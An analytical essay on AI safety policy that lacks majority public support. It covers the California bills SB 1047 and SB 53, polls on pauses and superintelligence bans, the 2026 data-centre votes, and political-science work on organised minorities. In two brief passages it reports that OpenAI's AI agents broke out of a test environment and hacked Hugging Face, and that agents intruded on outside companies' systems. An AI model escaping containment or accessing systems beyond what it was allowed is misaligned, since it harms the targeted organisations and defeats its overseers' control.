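# How advocacy shapes AI safety policy that lacks majority public support

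## What it means for a policy to lack majority support

AI safety policy consists of the laws, executive orders and agreements that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Researchers, campaigners or companies often draft a proposal and then look for an official willing to take it up. Two such proposals reached California Governor Gavin Newsom. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the means of switching their models off, and it would have made them liable if the models did harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Exactly a year later,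 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish an account of the safety standards they follow, gives companies and the public a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, and protects whistleblowers (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

Voter opinion does not explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, and that it lacked a basis in evidence. He cited no poll. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten voters favoured the bill. The institute had agreed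 the poll's wording with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation.

A policy has majority support when more than half of the relevant public favour that specific policy in a sound poll. A poll of Americans at large may not reflect opinion in California, and people who favour "regulate AI" may not favour "stop training larger models". The soundness of the poll matters because much of the polling on AI comes from groups that campaign on it. Someone who says a safety measure lacks majority support could be describing any of four different situations.

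### Opposed, undecided, indifferent or blocked

A policy most clearly lacks majority support when most people oppose it. Few AI safety measures seem to face majority opposition in American polls. The clearest example in AI politics is full federal preemption, which would forbid states to make their own AI laws and which many safety advocates oppose. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, and 70% would leave states some authority. Supporters of preemption therefore have to rely on officials who either don't mind that voters disagree or expect them not to notice.

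A policy may also lack majority support because most people have no settled view, which probably describes California opinion on SB 1047. The American Prospect reported 77% support in a May 2024 poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of one of the bill's backers. By August, the *August 2024 statewide survey polling memo SB 1047* (2024) showed 28% support and 46% opposition among respondents who had just read that such rules might drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state. Between those two polls, 34% of respondents answered "not sure" to one question in the AI Policy Institute's *SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024). Convictions rarely change that much in three months, and hardly anyone reads state bills, so respondents were more likely reacting to the description they were given. When opinion is this unsettled, a governor can take little direction from it, and whoever writes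 the description has a good deal of influence.

Another possibility is that most people favour the policy but give it little weight. Political scientists call this weight salience, meaning how much an issue counts relative to others, especially when people choose whom to vote for. Gallup found that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 54% want the government to write them. A legislator who ignores such a majority may face no electoral consequences. Exit polls from November 2026 illustrate this, although they asked about data centres rather than safety tests for AI models. CBS News's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. However, more than half of all voters called data centres a major factor in their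 choice, so low salience is not permanent.

Finally, most people may favour a policy that their leaders refuse. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that the White House instead reached a voluntary accord with the major AI companies, and that President Trump dismissed calls for more regulation because of competition with China.

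These situations can overlap, and they apply differently to the three proposals that dominate public argument about AI. A majority of the public supports general AI rules, but the issue has had little influence on how people vote, and federally the rules have lacked a president willing to support them.

Whether a pause in development has majority support depends on what alternatives the pollster offers. Common Dreams reported a survey in which 68% of likely voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose among several speeds, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) put the same finding in its headline. In an AI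 Policy Institute poll, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat "no regulation" by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. A majority therefore wants development to go slower, which the president resists, but there is no settled majority for stopping it.

A conditional ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in all areas, polls well. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its figure calls for some caution, but *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building such systems.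 These figures suggest that the conditional ban is among the policies that most people favour and leaders refuse. There is less evidence of support for a permanent ban. The Sanders and Casar bill contains one, but respondents had to judge it together with the pause, so the 68% figure doesn't show how many would support the ban alone.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes the campaigners' demand for a prohibition that stays in place until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Under that wording, a divided public would keep the ban in force. The burden of winning public support, which usually falls on those who want a new restriction, would instead fall on those who want to lift the ban.

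### Who decides, and who can stop them

Advocates seek different kinds of decision, and each has its own veto points, the places in the process where somebody can stop a proposal.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can stop or undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A legislature, with the governor's or president's signature | A committee, either chamber, the governor or president; later the courts and, for a state law, Congress |
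| Executive order | A president or governor | The courts, the legislature, any successor |
| Agency rule | An agency, under powers from a statute | The courts, the legislature, the agency's next leadership |
| Veto | A governor or president | Two-thirds of each chamber |
| Voluntary accord | A government and the companies that sign | Any signatory that leaves or ignores it |

A bill's supporters have to win at every veto point, while its opponents need to win at only one. SB 1047 passed both chambers of the California legislature, but its opponents then had to persuade only the governor, who vetoed it. Safety advocates have the same advantage when they try to block a law, such as a federal bill to override the states. Veto points also limit what an election can change. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but they would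 still need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by Trump.

An executive order avoids most of these obstacles, which also makes it easier to undo. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged in December 2024 that President Biden's order on AI was at risk, and Trump revoked it the following month. A voluntary accord is even easier to obtain, because nobody has to accept a legally enforceable duty.

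The general public makes none of the decisions in the table. It decides directly only on ballot measures, where a majority wins. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted 41 local votes on data centres in 2026, and the industry lost 40 of them. Other decisions are made by a majority of a committee or legislative chamber, or by one person.

### Inside and outside

Broadly, advocates can work directly with officials through briefings, drafting and advice (inside advocacy), or put pressure on them through protest, media, petitions and elections (outside advocacy). Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes much the same choice in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, though without using these terms. She writes that advocates can take better arguments straight to decision-makers, or raise public concern so that it puts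 indirect pressure on them. Both routes assume that the audience would care more if it knew more, which she calls a reasonable but limited assumption. For officials who will not come to care, she suggests proposals that also serve a goal they already have. A government that wants growth or national security has its own reasons to track what AI systems can do, and any government has reasons to prepare for a large cyberattack.

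The best approach for advocates depends partly on public opinion. When voters have no settled view, an official may have heard about a bill from only a dozen people, so a good briefing can have a large effect. If a large majority supports a policy but a leader refuses to adopt it, briefing that leader again looks like a poor use of time. Advocates will do better to make refusal more politically damaging or to go to another level of government. California's governor, for example, presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by federal inaction.

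The same groups are active on both routes. Policy institutes write proposals and commission research, and some of them, such as the AI Policy Institute, run the polls that others quote. Campaign groups mobilise support and lobby. Three of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, backed the vetoed bill together, as their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) shows. They formed the core of a small coalition, meaning a few organisations, experts or legislators who act together without a mass membership.

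Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are on more than one side. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to a political network that wants binding rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman helped fund a rival network that wants one federal law in place of state laws, as did the venture capital investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

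The last group is populists of the left and right. Sanders is the best known on the left, and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Gage finds the two camps united against data centres, though the left-wing populists she describes care mainly about who controls AI, and not all of them would see themselves as a safety movement. Such allies add numbers but can also cause problems. Leicht thought the actors' union SAG-AFTRA's endorsement of SB 1047 made it easier for critics to portray the bill's supporters as people protecting their own jobs.

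### Six questions for any case

Cases as different as a vetoed state bill and a White House accord become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

1. What did the public and the leaders think? The answer has to name the policy, the public and the date, for the reasons that the polls on SB 1047 make plain.

2. What harm had people already felt? A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that puts a problem before the public and officials at once. SB 1047 had no such event behind it. Leicht argues that rules for dangers still to come impose their costs immediately and make nobody's near-term life better, which is a recipe for unpopularity. By the autumn of 2026 the situation had changed: OpenAI had acknowledged in July that its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI community.

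3. What draft was ready? A policy window is a short period in which officials can take a decision that was politically out of reach before. It may close before anyone has written a bill, so Whittlestone advises advocates to prepare blueprints that have no chance today.

4. Who had access to the person deciding? Sometimes there is a dominant voice, the person or group whose account of the problem and its remedy decision-makers hear most and trust most. After the veto, Newsom had a report from experts he had chosen himself, among them the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and his office credits SB 53 to their recommendations. That is the governor's own account. A press release would hardly credit lobbyists.

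5. What did opponents get? Concessions may buy them off, or may only weaken the measure. Leicht observed that the critics of SB 1047 mostly kept up their opposition after its supporters had given ground, and he expected them to be more effective the next time. Ten months after he wrote, California had a law anyway, with lighter duties.

6. Did the result last? A signature settles less than it seems to. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought the law could become a template for other states, provided that Congress did not override it first.

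## What the public wants on AI, and how much it cares

Americans favour rules for AI by wide margins. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. "Guardrails" is a vague term, so a more useful result from the same poll is that 86% supported independent safety standards and 9% opposed them. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed progress.

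The Gallup figure is reassuring because most of the other good polls come from September 2026, when concern may have been near a peak. AI agents had intruded on outside companies' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

### Majorities by policy and country

The polling organisation AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is the president's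 main argument against regulation.

People who agree that AI is moving "too fast" can still disagree about the remedy. Public First, a London research firm, put a more specific choice to adults in six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American result, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives the British and German results. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey on that bill by the polling firm Data for Progress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports NBC News's November 2026 exit poll, which asked voters about data centres.

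| Policy | Question, in substance | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General rules | How important is it that the US establish guardrails for AI? | US adults, published 30 September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 91% important, 7% not |
| Safety standards | Should AI companies have to meet independent standards, even if that slows development? | Same poll | 86% support, 9% oppose |
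| Pause | Is AI good enough now, so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it go on for the sake of significant benefits? | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 (Blaze Media) | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Pause | Same question | Over 2,000 adults in each country, same dates (Digi24) | Britain 51% pause, Germany 45% |
| Pause plus permanent superintelligence ban | Do you support the Sanders and Casar proposal? | More than 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | 68% support, 25% oppose |
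| Conditional superintelligence ban | Should nobody develop it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable? | Americans, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 64% agree |
| Data-centre limits | Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | US midterm voters, November 2026 (Nazzaro and Frazin) | 76% oppose |

A pause on its own is the only policy here without a clear majority. Even the British 51% is not clearly a majority, since Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. Support for continuing development is much further from a majority, at no more than 40% in any of the six countries, and 22% of Americans didn't know. Slowing down is the more popular option, as CBS News found in a survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September.

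In the Politico poll, 53% of Britons would accept their country falling behind in AI if that made the technology safer, and Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports the same share in Canada. Advocates of regulation also cite a figure of 89% support in Britain for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. American opinion on the race with other countries depends more on party. Irtafax reports that almost half of Trump's 2024 voters want the United States to stay ahead in AI even if that means taking risks.

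In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). People who enjoy using chatbots can still want new ones to be inspected.

### How much voters care

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI low among their worries, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

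Sixteen months later, in an NBC News poll of October 2026, still only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But in NBC's later exit poll, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, which together make up the 56% that newspapers quoted.

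The 3% and the 56% are compatible because the October question allowed only one answer, whereas voters leaving the polls could call any number of issues a major factor. Data centres therefore mattered to most voters in November 2026, though very few ranked them first. CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten called corruption and the cost of living major factors. In NBC's exit poll, which allowed only one top issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration. Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite* does not list AI among the results, so it may not have been an option.

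Even that modest level of public concern moved politicians. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres, and he lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. The issue's effect on votes is less clear. *Reason* notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had by then adopted the same position.

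### What the data-centre votes were about

That 56% is hard to count as demand for AI safety laws, partly because reports of the exit poll disagree about what voters were rating. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the item as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as data centres alone. A voter afraid of rogue AI agents could have given the same answer as a farmer who doesn't want a substation next to his field.

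*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. Of these reasons, only distrust of AI and its industry comes close to a concern about AI safety, and that 13% includes people who simply dislike the companies.

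Reason takes electricity prices to be the main worry, which doesn't fit well with that 10%. But people tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and someone who writes about strained resources may also be thinking of their bill. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time" he asked people about their problems.

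Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, sees more in the vote. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods, as well as energy prices. His organisation has an interest in that interpretation, but the CBS News exit poll partly supports it. Voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. The harm that opponents have in mind could equally be job losses or a loss of human control over AI.

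The ballot measures leave less room for interpretation, because their texts specify what they do. The ones described here restrict data centres and don't require companies to test models for safety. All the measures were local, and the industry lost nearly every one. Tallies differ mainly in what they include. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50 for the whole year. The most common approach was to cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other measures dealt with the size of buildings, the loss of farmland or the public's say in large projects. A Kansas measure, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

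The margins also overstate opposition among the wider public. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restriction, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. But citizens had started more than half of the measures, so the voting took place where opposition was already organised. In the Ohio city of Urbana, 76% voted for an outright ban. A university poll reported in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) found smaller majorities across Ohio, where 55% of adults oppose data centres in their communities and 57% support legal restrictions and caps on power.

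An advocate has good grounds for telling a legislator that voters are angry about data centres, but not for saying that they voted for safety testing, because they cast those votes over other issues.

### How wording changes the result

Measured support for a pause can depend on how the question is asked. In the Data for Progress survey, 68% supported one, but only 48% did in the Public First poll later that month. Events between the polls are unlikely to explain the gap. Amodei called for slower development between the two, which should have raised the second figure if it had any effect.

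Data for Progress described a proposal and asked whether people supported it, while Public First gave a reason for pausing and a reason for carrying on and made respondents choose. People tend to agree with a proposal when they hear it by itself (acquiescence bias). Support was lower in the Public First poll, especially on the right, where 63% of Republicans backed the bill but only 44% of Trump's 2024 voters chose the pause. On the left, 72% of Democrats backed the bill and 58% of Harris's 2024 voters chose the pause.

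The two polls differed in more than their wording. One interviewed likely voters and the other all adults, and the bill contained more than a pause. A proper test would give each wording to a random half of one sample. The 20-point difference is only a rough guide to how much support falls once people hear the other side. Support for SB 1047 fell sharply after respondents read about lost jobs and investment, which also suggests that opposing arguments reduce support.

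Journalists also overstate the results. Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause, but the figures in its article ranged from 45% to 51%. Hendrix is more careful. He lists five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and notes that each used a different question.

Polls on AI fears, like polls on AI policies, give a different picture when people have to choose between options. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. A legislator who reads only the first result will probably overestimate demand for rules against loss of control.

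### Which messages move people to act

Worry is easy to express in a survey, and campaigners would rather know what gets people to act. Social Change Lab, a British non-profit that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults and published it in March 2026. It randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

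The environment message scored exactly 100, so the index is presumably scaled to the top message. If so, the extinction message's score of 14 means that it did much worse than the environment message, not that 14% of readers would act on it. More than a quarter of all participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, which is a better measure than stated intention. But that figure combines all the messages, so it can't be used to tell which messages produced the signatures.

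Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents and also found that existential risk performed worst, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. They suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect with a danger unlike anything in their lives. The paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms, a strategy in which they have a stake, since two of them work for Seismic and another for the communications agency Blue State.

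The two studies had similar results on extinction but different results on jobs, which ranked first in one and well below the environment in the other. This may be because people feel they can't fight a job loss on their own, whereas they can oppose a data centre at a scheduled planning hearing.

Some critics of the AI safety movement worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing them news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. These findings are compatible with those of the Social Change Lab trial, which measured willingness to act, because the extinction message can raise concern without getting people to act.

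All three studies predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that loss of control fails as a message partly because nobody has experienced it, which is less true since the hack. The rankings can probably shift quickly. Social Change Lab saw anger about child safety surge in its participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images peaked.

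Some advocates cite Seismic's five-country survey as evidence that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but the survey cannot show a change over time because it was a single round of interviews in June 2025. The 67% must come from an earlier poll, quite possibly with a different question. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic's report among other polls, write that such concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026 comes from yet another question, but a figure that high would be surprising if the public had stopped worrying.

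## Why organised minorities can prevail over majorities

Most Americans want safety standards for AI companies, but few will do anything to get a law passed. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that protects everybody also protects the people who did nothing to pass it, so each person does best to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

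Suppose a law is worth V in total, a campaign for it costs C, and one person or company receives a fraction F of the benefit. Under Olson's condition, that person or company will pay for the campaign alone only if F × V is more than C. To use invented figures, a safety law might be worth $10 to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total, and a campaign for it might cost $20 million. No one would spend $20 million to gain $10, even though the public as a whole would gain far more than the campaign costs. If the law also costs five developers $50 million each, any one of them could spend $20 million to stop it and still be $30 million better off. The law might then fail even though its benefits are twelve times its costs.

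*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, lists three exceptions: selective incentives, by-products and coercion. A selective incentive is a benefit that only members get, such as cheap insurance. A by-product is lobbying by an organisation that people joined for another reason. Coercion includes compulsory union dues. AI safety groups mostly don't rely on any of these. They have donors who care enough about the outcome to pay for the work themselves, so a small coalition can exist without a mass membership.

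### Who pays and who gains

Olson's argument explains why developers organise more easily than the public, but not every law pits the two against each other. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people (concentrated) or on nearly everyone (diffuse). The AI examples in the last column are not his.

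| Wilson's name | Costs | Benefits | Who organises | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Concentrated | Diffuse | Mainly opponents | Compulsory safety tests for frontier developers |
| Client politics | Diffuse | Concentrated | Mainly beneficiaries | Federal preemption of state AI laws |
| Interest-group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | Both sides | A data centre beside a particular town |
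| Majoritarian politics | Diffuse | Diffuse | Neither side much | Safety research paid for out of general taxation |

Most AI safety rules fit what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A handful of companies would pay for the tests, while everyone would get a lower chance of disaster, a benefit too small for any one person to notice. Wilson thought such laws could still pass if a skilled advocate spoke for the people who would benefit and put opponents on the defensive, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. The sponsor of an AI safety bill, such as Wiener, has a similar job.

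What people believe about costs and benefits matters as much as the real distribution, so both sides argue about where a bill belongs in the table. Opponents of SB 1047 said it would drive jobs and investment out of California, which presented a cost to a few developers as a cost to everyone. Critics of safety rules sometimes argue instead that large developers want expensive rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply, which would make the rules client politics. Preemption doesn't fit the table perfectly either. Most residents of a state would hardly notice losing its AI law, but its legislators and attorney general, who are already organised, would lose powers of their own.

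### Counting the votes that move

A legislator who wants to keep her seat cares about the people whose vote depends on the issue. Elections therefore may not correct this, even though voting takes little effort and supporters outnumber opponents.

Suppose a legislator's district has 100,000 voters, of whom 60,000 favour a safety law and 40,000 oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents would switch their vote over the law, she gains 600 votes by backing it and loses 2,000. With a 60–40 split, she loses votes on balance by backing the law whenever opponents are more than one and a half times as likely as supporters to switch.

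The numbers in this example are invented, and the result changes when the majority is very large. Quinnipiac found 86% of Americans in favour of independent safety standards and 9% against. At the same rates of switching, a legislator who backed the standards would gain 860 votes and lose 450. Opponents would have to be almost ten times as committed as supporters to cancel out a majority of that size. Few ordinary voters can feel so strongly against safety standards, so money, access to officials and the number of stages at which a bill can be blocked are more plausible obstacles than angry voters.

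### How often majorities get their way

Gilens and Page tried to measure how much average citizens, the economic elite and interest groups each influence federal policy. Gilens had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific policy change. For each question he estimated support at different income levels, counted the powerful interest groups on either side, and checked whether the change happened within four years. People in the middle of the income range represented the average citizen, and people at the 90th percentile, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, represented the economic elite.

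Taken separately, the preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predict what government does. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the estimated effect of average citizens' preferences fell from 0.64 to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. The effects were 0.76 for elites and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two groups' preferences held constant, a policy change had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans supported it and a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance rose from 16% when interest groups strongly opposed a change to 47% when they strongly favoured it. It stayed at around 30% whether almost no average citizens or a large majority of them wanted the change.

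The main difficulty with this result is that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of them. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies through. Government adopted 37% of the changes that the rich favoured and the middle class opposed, and 26% of those that the middle class favoured and the rich opposed.

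That 37% represents 40 policies that took effect although most middle-income Americans opposed them, including one that widened access to the abortion pill RU-486. So policy without majority support is fairly common, at least if middle-income opinion is a good guide to majority opinion, and it isn't always conservative. Of the changes adopted with the support of the rich despite middle-income opposition, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal.

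Gilens and his critics have argued about the data for over a decade. Bashir (2015) used a simulation to question the statistics, which Gilens (2016) called flawed. Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups disagree. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting what you want is different from having influence. He is right, because a citizen who wins only when richer people happen to agree with her has no protection when they stop agreeing.

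*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns 2026) is a newer criticism of Gilens's earlier work, which kept only policies where the support of rich and poor differed by more than ten points. That sample mixes policies that the rich like more with policies that the poor like more. The policies that the rich like more pass more often, and they also tend to have less support among the poor. Within each group, a policy is more likely to pass when more poor people support it, but that relationship almost vanished when Gilens pooled the groups, an example of Simpson's paradox. Enns simulated a country whose politicians listened equally to rich and poor, and Gilens's method still showed them ignoring the poor.

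Enns then tested his own correction on a simulated country whose politicians listened only to the rich, and the correction wrongly indicated that they listened to the poor as well. He concludes that these data can't settle whose preferences count. The 2014 model avoids the ten-point restriction, but Enns finds that its results depend on an estimate of measurement error that nobody can check. He also reports that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for business groups and mass-membership groups.

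In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns that the rich still seem to rule, and Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply towards the very top. The surveys don't reach people that rich. This is a serious gap for AI policy, because the opponents with the most at stake are companies and billionaires, and we can learn little about either from a household on $146,000. Opinions on AI also appear to differ by income. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the five countries Seismic surveyed, better-off people were more optimistic about AI and people on lower incomes worried more.

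Gilens and Page found that business groups as a whole had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups. They attribute this chiefly to numbers, since about twice as many business groups took part in a typical issue. Individually, the two kinds of group were about equally influential. This offers only limited encouragement to a small safety coalition, because the membership groups in the data had established reputations for power, such as the pensioners' lobby AARP. The full model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, which leaves a lot of room for the influence of particular sponsors, events and drafts.

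State governments are a better comparison for laws like SB 53. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies, in areas including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. They found that a state is much more likely to have a policy when more of its people want it, but that policy matches what the majority wants only half the time.

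The two findings can both be true if states wait for more than a bare majority. If a typical state acted only once support passed 65%, for example, policy would track opinion closely, but majorities of 55% would still lose. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and healthcare, notes that Lax and Phillips found a closer match between policy and opinion on issues that get more public attention, and it confirms with newer data that the democratic deficit persists.

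Matsusaka (2025) finds that individual legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, though policies match it only about half the time. The figures come from different sets of issues, so the gap is only suggestive. But one would expect such a gap if many popular proposals never reach a vote, or pass one chamber and fail in the other.

### Does quiet help safety advocates?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gains when an issue lacks the public attention that could bring policy closer to what the majority wants. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that few voters follow. Politicians had little to gain from mastering it, so they deferred to people who already had, usually company managers. Managers also did much of the rule-writing, in informal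 committees. When the public did pay attention, as it did to executive pay, managers found it much harder to get their way.

Early federal debate on AI fits this account fairly well. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for 15 hours in total. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. According to Leach, they gave senators a picture of what AI is and where it is going, then used it to present some kinds of regulation as unworkable or even anti-American. An official who learns about a technology from the companies that sell it may never hear a serious case for the options those companies dislike.

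Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that low public attention favours AI companies, because elites and institutions then decide policy. In the United States, they write, that means the technology lobby and an administration friendly to it. They point to the cryptocurrency industry, whose political success AI companies are now trying to copy.

Not all industry witnesses oppose regulation. Dario Amodei testified in July 2023 alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who warn of catastrophic risks, and company insiders testified at the last hearing. In Culpepper's account, influence depends on expertise and access, and safety researchers can have both. Low public attention can also keep an issue out of partisan conflict.

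Companies still have advantages that no institute can match. They know the most about their own models, they can threaten to move elsewhere, and they can afford to follow every bill in every state. Low public attention therefore probably helps safety advocates pass measures that companies can tolerate, but helps companies block the ones they can't. The outcomes of SB 1047 and SB 53 fit that pattern, though two bills are weak evidence. Advocates who want something costly, such as a pause, will probably need public attention, with the risk that the public focuses on a different issue, as voters did with data centres.

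### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). As Gilens and Page note, the side with more money, members and lobbyists had only a modest advantage. Defending existing policy was a bigger advantage. On most of the issues, policy was the same four years later. This is partly because existing policy already reflects earlier fights, so the stronger side has often got most of what it wants before a new campaign begins.

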